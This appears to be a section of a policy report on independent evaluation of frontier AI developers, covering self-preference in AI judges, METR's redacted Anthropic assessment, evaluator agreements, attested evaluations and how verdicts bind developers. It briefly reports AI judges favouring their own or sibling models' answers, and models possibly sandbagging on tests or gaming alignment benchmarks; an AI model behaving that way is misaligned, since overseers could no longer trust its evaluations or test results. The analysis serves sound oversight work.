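### When the appraiser is an AI model

The shortage of evaluators also means that AI models now do much of the reading and grading. A model can favour its own work even though it has no salary or career to protect.

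A model's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure because the model may prefer an answer of its own that really is better. To separate bias from deserved preference, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematical, factual and programming questions with checkable answers. Much of the preference that capable models showed for their own answers was deserved. The undeserved part appeared mainly when the judging model had itself answered the question wrongly. Stronger models answered wrongly less often but showed more bias when they did. Letting the model reason at length before judging reduced the bias.

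This is awkward for safety evaluation, where people most need a judge to catch the tested model's mistakes. A judge is more likely to approve a result if it would have made the same mistake.

A developer's model may also favour its siblings. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues compared the scores of nine AI judges with those of human experts on more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the quality of the answers justified, and did the same for other models from their own developers. A simple version of the calculation is

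bias = (judge's score − human score) for related models − (judge's score − human score) for unrelated models.

Suppose human experts give both groups an average of 7 out of 10, while the judge gives related models 8 and the others 7.4. The judge's scores are 0.4 points too high for both groups, and its bias towards related models adds a further 0.6.

Those two models are old by now, but newer models still have the problem. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. This shows that greater ability has not made models reliable judges of their own work on tasks without an answer key. However, the finding concerns research tasks rather than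 safety verdicts, and it does not show that a model prefers another model from its own developer to a rival's.

This makes Anthropic's check for favouritism in its audit of Mythos Preview look less reassuring. Both judges, Mythos Preview itself and Claude Opus 4.6, were Anthropic models, so a preference for the whole family would have raised both sets of scores, and comparing them would not have revealed it. A judge from another developer would have been a better comparison, if Anthropic could have shared the transcripts safely. Even that judge would miss a mistake common to all current models, so people need to do some of the checking.

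Independent evaluators have the same problem when they use the developer's tools. METR's investigators at OpenAI relied on AI agents for much of their analysis and used free credits for OpenAI's models, so they may have used the company's own models to help decide which of its transcripts deserved attention.

Gujarat's repeat visits suggest having human graders recheck a random sample of the judge's work without seeing its scores. Rechecking 5% of 100,000 transcripts at five minutes each would take about 417 hours, or about two weeks for a team of five. The sample should include transcripts that the judge passed as harmless, because rechecking only the alarming ones would correct its false alarms but not reveal the problems it missed.

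## How much of a verdict outsiders can check

Rechecking an appraiser's work requires the evidence behind it, but customers, legislators and most researchers have only the published report. What they can check therefore depends largely on what the developer lets the appraiser publish. For its *Independent Assessment* of November 2026, which measured how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, METR saw far more evidence than it could publish.

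### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

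METR calls the access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The access included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used at each stage, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR was therefore appraising evidence that Anthropic had produced.

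The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. To date unreleased models, it could use the day most employees gained access to them. Scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

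That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, the recent acceleration would look larger than it was.

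Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

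The 80% figure is the least well supported of these numbers. One researcher told METR that AI had let people try many ideas they would once have skipped, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight, much as it had doubted an earlier staff survey (METR, 2026). A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run.

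The share matters if Anthropic's threshold for automated research, a doubling of the rate of progress, counts only AI's contribution. If the overall rate has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the rate to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times its old level.

If the overall rate has tripled, the same share gives 2.6. Uncertainty about either number could therefore leave it unclear whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed it.

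### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

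The public wording was consistent with an estimate of 1.97, but it made a close call sound settled. If the error around that estimate followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, a value invented for illustration, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 would be about 46%. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but not enough for a reader to describe it as "not yet".

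The difference in substance is also small. By Anthropic's measure of effective computing power, 1.97 times the normal rate means growth of 9^1.97, or about 76-fold, in a year, compared with 81-fold at double the rate. A reader told only that the factor was below 2 could have thought it was anywhere from just above 1 to just under 2.

Secrecy doesn't convincingly explain the omission. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's publications in November, yet this comparison became public. In August, Anthropic could have said that its estimate was close to 2 without revealing how it improves its models, even if the figure was more sensitive then because the models it described were newer.

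### What a reader can verify

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to say when this affected its findings. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

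| METR's finding | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 | Benchmark results for released models, and how the estimate changes under other assumptions | The scores of unreleased models and the dates when staff began using them |
| Growth in computing power does not explain this | Very little | Anthropic's internal data on training |
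| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | That METR calls this a subjective estimate | Some of the evidence for weighing AI against other causes |
| METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Almost nothing | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

The first finding depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend, and they help raise the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier system card, to 1.9. If Anthropic releases the models, outsiders may be able to check some of these scores by running the same benchmarks, but by then the finding will be out of date.

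Redaction does more harm when the evidence is ambiguous, because another expert might interpret it differently. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. It acknowledges that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". If Anthropic had hidden only a single decisive measurement, readers could reasonably have accepted METR's word for what it showed.

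Readers can still look for signs of whether to trust that judgement. METR disclosed that its team was not unanimous, and it published analyses that weakened the headline finding. According to Mowshowitz, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. These are reasons to trust METR, but they don't let readers check its work.

Some of the caution in a verdict is also lost when others summarise it. AP (2026) reported the assessment as finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks. That restriction matters because much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, warns that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

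### Anthropic's reasons and Parliament's request

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing methods that speed it up could increase that danger. But the same details are also commercially valuable to Anthropic, and an outsider who cannot see them cannot tell whether safety or profit decided a particular redaction.

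Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard for others to verify. The letter called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

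Byrne (2026) replied the same day, accepting that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but arguing that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is a good one. Anthropic's stated reason is that information could reach other developers, and a confidential copy would allow that only if somebody leaked it. The company could reasonably ask who would read the report, how the committee would store it and whether its members could be bound to secrecy. It could also offer a reading room instead of a copy. The committee would probably need technical advisers to understand the material, and each one adds to the risk of a leak. These difficulties could be negotiated, and White mentions none of them in the letter.

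### Terms of publication at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's terms with METR changed while the assessment was under way. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff would have employee-like access, working in its offices and on its equipment. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access instead.

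Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic describes these redactions as narrow. After the November assessment, that description needs to be tested, and one simple measure would be the share of METR's most informative evidence that is made public. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

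OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays under the terms it set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What limits its report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across the company, with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require some redactions |
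| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models subvert their developer's control | OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence; what employees say needs confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The assessment covers that run only; a separate one on monitoring has preliminary agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well internal tests capture deception and manipulation | A six-week pilot |
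| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, although Goodfire will publish some findings |

Delaying a finding can do as much damage as redacting it when the finding is about a model close to launch. If an evaluator finishes a week before release and OpenAI obtains a 30-day delay, customers will use the model for more than three weeks before they can read the verdict. METR published its assessment of Anthropic one week after its work there ended, which suggests that checking a long report for secrets need not take months.

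Scope limits are easier to overlook than redactions because they leave no blacked-out lines. OpenAI chose the training run that METR examines. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, design experiments and search the records, but however well it does this, it could miss the worst behaviour if that arose in a different run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access, and also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

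Apollo's redaction terms are more careful than a general right to remove confidential material. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess, so readers can distinguish them from subjects it examined and found satisfactory.

The term on employees is more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects readers from rumours and mistakes, but it also gives OpenAI the most control over evidence it would least like to confirm, such as an engineer's remark that a monitor is often switched off. If OpenAI declines to attest to the remark, Apollo can look for the monitor's logs. If it finds none, it may report only that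 OpenAI declined to attest to something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

### When employees talk to an appraiser

Employees also need to know what they can safely tell an evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

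The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without knowing what information passed to METR, by what route and under which policy. The two accounts are also partly compatible. Someone whose job is to inform an evaluator can still break a rule on handling information, and a company that enforces the rule for ordinary security reasons can still frighten other staff. An appraiser should take that fear seriously whichever account is right, because if staff become more guarded, the evaluator will hear fewer concerns and may mistake this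 for an improvement.

Such disputes would be less likely if the company and the evaluator agreed on a written rule in advance. The rule could name the topics that staff may discuss freely, the systems they must use to share documents, and a person who can quickly settle doubtful cases. It could also protect employees who follow it in good faith. Seeing the rule would help readers of the final report interpret an absence of complaints.

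### What a checkable report contains

Access alone does not make a report checkable. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's new access, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Part of the problem is that developers, as Cotra observes, do not make the kind of structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or falsify.

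A reporting standard can help with this. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed one in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological abilities, and sets out what a developer's report should disclose about them:

- why the test is relevant to a particular threat
- how its makers built, graded and scored it
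- which version of the model they tested and how they drew out its abilities
- how the model performed, with the uncertainty
- how people or other comparison groups performed
- how the developer interpreted the results.

The standard also comes with model examples and a three-page template. A standard like this lets an outsider judge whether a report contains enough detail to assess the work. It does not guarantee that the details are true, and a developer could fill in every field for a badly chosen test.

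The last item, a rule that every comparison with a threshold must include the central estimate and a range, would have improved Anthropic's August statement the most. It would have required something like "just below 2, and plausibly above it". The rule would have changed METR's assessment little, because METR already gave its range and the main alternative analyses. METR's readers lack the underlying data, which no template can supply while the developer keeps it secret.

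Different readers can instead get different levels of access. The public could get the claims, methods, ranges and a description of every important redaction. Legislators and regulators could read the redacted evidence in confidence, as Byrne has asked to do, and a second evaluation team could work with the raw data on the developer's premises. This arrangement works only if these groups report to one another. The second team, for example, would need the right to tell the public that it disagreed with the first, even if it could not publish its reasons.

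It should also be normal for a report to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Kalkar and colleagues would allow this verdict where no reliable method exists, and it is just as appropriate where a developer refuses a request or an experiment fails. Otherwise, an evaluator under pressure to say "safe" or "unsafe" may present weak evidence as reassuring. The evaluator should say what evidence would have changed the result. From a verdict such as "Insufficient evidence, because the developer withheld the monitoring logs", the developer can see what to fix and everyone else can see who is responsible for the gap.

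An evaluator and its readers can reasonably reach different verdicts. METR saw enough to conclude that there was no clear bottleneck to further acceleration. A parliamentary committee with only the redacted report could accept this on METR's authority, or it could find that it has too little evidence to judge for itself, without implying that METR was wrong.

### An attested evaluation, step by step

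Cryptography and secure hardware can reduce how much a reader has to take on trust. Suppose a developer says its model correctly answered fewer than 20% of 500 secret biology questions. The developer will not share the model's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the model), and the evaluator will not share the questions in case they end up in training data.

A secure chip can act as a neutral room. It runs a program in an isolated area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look into or alter, and it signs a statement of which program it loaded. The evaluation would then go as follows:

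1. The developer fixes the model. It puts the weights through a hash function, which turns any file into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Changing one weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from it to the weights. The file should include the model's instructions, tools and filters as well, since these also affect its answers.
2. The evaluator fixes the test by publishing a fingerprint of the questions and answer key together with a long random number. Without the random number, somebody who guessed the questions could confirm the guess by hashing them.
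3. Both sides inspect the program that will run the test. It must ask each question an agreed number of times, score the answers and release only the total. They publish its fingerprint too.
4. The chip loads the program and signs a measurement of it, along with a fresh random number from the evaluator, so that nobody can reuse an old statement. Once each side has checked this, the developer sends the program the key to the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends the key to the encrypted questions. Neither sees the other's secret.
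5. The program confirms that the weights and questions match the published fingerprints, and runs the test. The chip then signs

   (model fingerprint, test fingerprint, program fingerprint, random number, score).

6. Anyone can check the signature using the chip manufacturer's public key and compare the fingerprints with the published ones.

If the signed score is 17%, an outsider can confirm that a specific program ran a specific test on a specific model and got 17%, without trusting the developer's or the evaluator's staff. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype of such a system that ran typical benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1, so it goes further than Sokolov's software imitation of a security chip.

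Zero-knowledge proofs can replace some of the trust in the chip. They let a developer show that a hidden model with a given fingerprint produced certain outputs, without revealing anything else about the model. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) applied this to benchmark results in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so secure hardware is more practical for very large models.

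### What the signature leaves open

Hardware attestation is reliable only if the hardware is secure. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from secure systems by Intel and AMD, and could then forge attestations. An attacker would usually have to break into a data centre to get that access, but the developer may already own the one used for the evaluation. The evaluator could instead use a machine in a neutral location, if the developer would allow its encrypted weights to leave the building.

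A valid signature also says nothing about results that the developer kept to itself. Suppose that each slightly different version of a model has a 10% chance of getting a reassuring score by luck. A developer that tests 20 versions has a

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

chance of getting at least one such score, and could publish only that. The remedy is a public log in which the evaluator records every run before anyone knows its result, so that a missing score is visible.

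The fingerprint identifies a file, but customers use a service that may be running a different one. If the developer updates the model the next day, the signature remains valid, but only for a version that nobody is running. For customers to check which version they are using, the service would have to run on secure hardware and give them a fresh signed fingerprint to compare with the tested one.

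None of these methods can show whether the test was any good. The 500 questions might cover facts that a student can look up, while the danger lies in practical help with laboratory work. The model might have detected that it was being tested and underperformed. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks, and a signed score on a gamed benchmark would be authentic but misleading. The chip also can't determine whether 17% is low enough, so someone has to choose the 20% limit and defend it.

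With these tools, outsiders could have checked more of METR's assessment. Anthropic could have had a secure chip sign the benchmark scores of its unreleased models, and published fingerprints of those models on the day staff began using them. Readers could then have confirmed the scores and dates behind the 1.9 without learning how the models worked. With a zero-knowledge proof, Anthropic could also show that its hidden figures for computing power grew by less than a stated amount. The proof would cover only the figures Anthropic had entered, so someone would still have to compare them with the machines.

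Signing every score would not settle which assumptions to use. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 on the same scores, depending on the assumptions, and signatures would not have narrowed that range. They also would not have shown how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than hiring. Outsiders need to see the arguments for those judgements and enough of the evidence to disagree with them.

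## What makes those who act follow the verdict

Even if readers could check every figure in METR's November assessment and agreed with Cotra that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research, Anthropic would not have to stop anything. Under the policy it adopted in July 2026, the company itself determines whether it has crossed the threshold, so nobody else's verdict counts. Its planned measures for that threshold include research into unusually strong security, complete logs of its AI development, and risk reports with outside review. Its recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. For example, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic aims to meet these recommendations but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

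METR appraised the evidence in this case, but Anthropic kept control of the decision rule. An independent verdict does not bind the party relying on it if that party may ignore the verdict or rewrite the rule that would have required it to act.

### What each verdict should lead to

At the bank, the network team decides in advance what the switch will do with each kind of verdict. An AI model has several relying parties, and each needs instructions of its own. One plausible set would be:

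| Verdict | Developer deciding on release | Customer deciding on a purchase | Government overseeing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | May release the model in the form the appraiser tested | May buy it for the uses the verdict covers | Does not intervene, but can reopen the case |
| Adverse | Fixes the fault and arranges a retest, or holds the model back | Suspends the affected uses or adds safeguards | Investigates, and orders a halt if the law allows |
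| Insufficient evidence | Supplies what is missing and follows the default meanwhile | Treats the model as unassessed | Demands the evidence and enforces the default |

Following a verdict is mostly voluntary at present. After an adverse verdict, a developer can still release the model unless its own framework, a contract or a law forbids it, and a customer can keep using the model to screen job applicants. The Illinois attorney general can act against a developer that breaks the state's AI safety act, but a dangerous model is not in itself a breach of the act.

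A rule for how to act on a verdict is most needed when the verdict is "insufficient evidence". Without one, a developer can present that verdict as "no danger found", while a cautious customer treats it as a failure.

### When no verdict arrives in time

An appraisal that is still unfinished on the release date also leaves the relying party without an answer, so the rule needs a default, which is either to proceed or to wait. Waiting makes sense if it costs less than the harm the appraisal would probably prevent. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, d the share of dangerous models that the appraiser would catch, L the loss from releasing a dangerous one, and k the cost of each week's delay. Leaving aside false alarms, waiting w weeks is better when

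w × k < p × d × L.

If p is 2%, d is 80% and L is $10 billion, the right side is $160 million. At a cost of $20 million a week, waiting is worthwhile for up to eight weeks. But a developer that would bear only 5% of the loss would calculate the right side as $8 million and stop waiting after less than three days. This is a good reason not to let the developer choose the default alone.

Each default also affects how people behave before the deadline. If the release goes ahead when the verdict is late, the developer gains by handing over its logs slowly. If the release waits, an understaffed evaluator can block a harmless model without giving a reason. The rule could therefore depend on who caused the delay. The release would wait if the developer had withheld evidence, but the model could go to a limited group of users if the evaluator had missed an agreed deadline. The case for waiting is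 strongest when the developer plans to let people download the model.

The Illinois act in effect lets releases proceed. It requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or at release, and the yearly audit is not tied to release dates. The closest the act comes to blocking a model is a filing requirement. From 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its owners, addresses and contacts, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

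### From a public reply to a report to government

Where no law makes a developer act on a verdict, an agreement with the evaluator can at least require it to respond. A public reply is the weakest such requirement. Charnock and colleagues propose a version for embedded assessments in which the developer sets a timetable for the recommendations it adopts and explains why it declines any others. The evaluator can suggest a period for fixing each fault and then check the repair. A company could decline every recommendation and still comply, but investors and regulators could quote its published reasons. Even this requirement disappears if the agreement contains an optional exit clause that would let the developer block the findings, although the purpose and dates of the assessment would remain public.

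Making a named senior employee accountable for the response is a little stronger, because the team whose work is criticised can no longer keep the criticism to itself. Charnock and colleagues give Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer as an example. They warn that such a person may play down awkward findings or lack the authority to act on them. At Anthropic the first danger seems greater, since the officer also helps approve releases and might be answering criticism of his own decision.

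METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring in March apparently had no formal procedure for escalating a concern. METR found a bug that left some of AI agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. The quick fix is encouraging, but fixing a bug costs a company far less than postponing a model for three months, and METR's report does not describe what would have happened if Anthropic had refused.

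The next step is to take the concern to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This helps only if the body is independent of management and can compel it to act. The agreement also has to define which concerns are serious enough to take there, which Charnock and colleagues leave open. An evaluator who visits once a year may not learn until the next visit that the company did nothing, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment.

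Notice to a government body is the strongest of their options. The evaluator would send officials a largely unredacted report. The agreement would specify in advance which body receives it and what justifies sending it, such as a possible breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. Officials may be able to investigate and order repairs even if the developer disputes the finding. Charnock and colleagues expect such notice to be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary, because developers may not invite evaluators who can report to officials.

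They would also protect individual evaluators who report serious dangers directly to the authorities. The whistleblower section of the Illinois act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. An outside evaluator is probably not one of them, so the assessment agreement would need to provide similar protection.

### Fines, insurers and buyers

Of the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, only the Illinois act requires audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must describe any material departure from the act's requirements and recommend improvements, but the developer does not have to adopt them. Under the act, a bad audit does not trigger a separate penalty or require the developer to stop developing or using a model.

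The attorney general could still sue over the conduct that the auditor found, but nobody else can sue under the act. A developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a developer with revenue of $500 million a year, about the smallest that the audit rule covers, $1 million is roughly 18 hours of revenue. The maximum is the same for a developer that hires no auditor, so one that expected a damning report would have little financial reason to commission it.

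The fine also depends on which document counts as the developer's framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements. Its separate Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its voluntary policy. A company might therefore break a promise in its voluntary policy without breaching the legally enforceable document, although a court could decide that the two overlap.

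Audits are voluntary under California's SB 813, and a bad verdict has even fewer consequences. In the text that GovBuddy reproduces, failing to meet a standard identified under the law does not by itself create liability. A court may consider an audit, but only after a model has caused harm.

Buyers and insurers could do more than any of these laws, because they can refuse to deal with a developer without proving that it broke a rule. Losing a customer that spends $50 million a year would cost a developer more than 16 of Illinois's largest fines. An insurer could require a current favourable verdict for cover, which would put pressure even on developers whose customers never read the reports. But a buyer may have no equally capable model to switch to, and an insurer may simply charge more. Buyers also have no leverage over a model that the developer uses only internally.

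### Anthropic's promise to pause

A developer can also escape a verdict by changing its decision rule. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI describes the commitment as covering deployment too. Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, on 24 February 2026. It now publishes a roadmap of non-binding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them.

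Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

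It also argues that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Some arithmetic shows what this argument needs. Suppose that five developers each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is

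1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%.

If one of the five developers stops and the others carry on as before, the total risk falls to 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%. The pause increases the total risk only if it raises the risk from each of the other four above about 1.25%. That could happen if the others relied on safety research by the developer that paused. If that developer had been more careful than its rivals, it would have created less of the risk, so a smaller effect on the others would be enough. A pause could therefore increase the total risk, but this is far from certain, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation its policy describes "has not yet arisen".

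Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic has retained some commitments that apply when it is confident that other developers are doing the same. These may help developers slow down together, but they do not limit a company whose rivals refuse.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider's personal defence of the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair answer to the charge of breaking a promise, but it means the original commitment to pause was never as firm as many people thought.

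Anthropic handled the change better than it might have. Stelling and colleagues had earlier found that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders struggle to tell this from sensible adaptation without change logs. Anthropic announced its change, explained it and keeps a log. It also made the change before reaching the levels that called for the strictest safeguards. But it already knew that some models had "clearly approached" its thresholds, so it chose the new rule with some knowledge of the results. The log lists four more versions between April and July 2026, so a reader of any verdict has to check which version was in force.

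### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI wrote a possible revision into its rule in advance. When it issued OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in April of that year, it explained in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

1. It would rigorously confirm that the risks in the outside world had changed.
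2. It would publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

OpenAI's reasoning is similar to Anthropic's, that withholding a dangerous ability may protect few people if it is already available elsewhere. OpenAI's version is easier to anticipate than a later repeal, and the duty to announce an adjustment would let others object.

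Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The main problem with such clauses, which Stelling and colleagues identify, is that developers that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together. If one company releases a model with poor safeguards, and a second lowers its own to slightly above that level, a third can then point to two competitors instead of one. Each step may add little risk, but together the steps can add a great deal.

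OpenAI's third condition would guard against this if somebody applied it strictly, but OpenAI judges its own compliance. An outside appraiser could check whether the rival's system was as dangerous as OpenAI believed, and whether weaker safeguards would add to the risk.

Rules sometimes need correcting, so delaying changes would be more practical than promising never to make them. A developer could agree to apply any weaker rule only to models whose evaluation had not yet begun, so that it could not change the rule to let a model with bad results pass. The Illinois act requires only a published justification for the change.

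### The case against binding verdicts

A law could avoid these problems by making the verdict binding, so that an adverse finding automatically stopped a release. But this would give evaluators great power over people they don't answer to. An evaluator that wrongly blocked a useful medical model would suffer almost none of the harm, and patients could not vote it out. Under SB 813, California will write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must take into account conflicts of interest, misrepresentation and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's competence. The procedures may remove a bad evaluator, but they give a developer no way to appeal an honest mistake.

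Automatic consequences could also make appraisers less candid. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who fear legal action may narrow their tests or soften their conclusions, and knowing that an adverse verdict will halt a launch could have a similar effect. An appraiser might write "adverse" at 60% confidence if the developer only had to reply in public, but want 90% if the verdict would stop a release. The appraiser would then report findings between those levels as "insufficient evidence" or even as favourable, and a customer with a smaller decision to make would lose a useful warning.

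Appraisers could avoid part of this by reporting a probability, as Jeffrey proposed. An adverse finding could also have a less drastic consequence than a veto. It might start a compulsory two-week wait, after which a named executive could release the model only by signing a published explanation, and would be responsible for overruling the finding. During the wait, a government body with the unredacted report could extend it. The evaluator could then delay a release but not forbid it, and only a body that answers to the public could order a long halt. If that body did nothing, the developer could still release a dangerous model.
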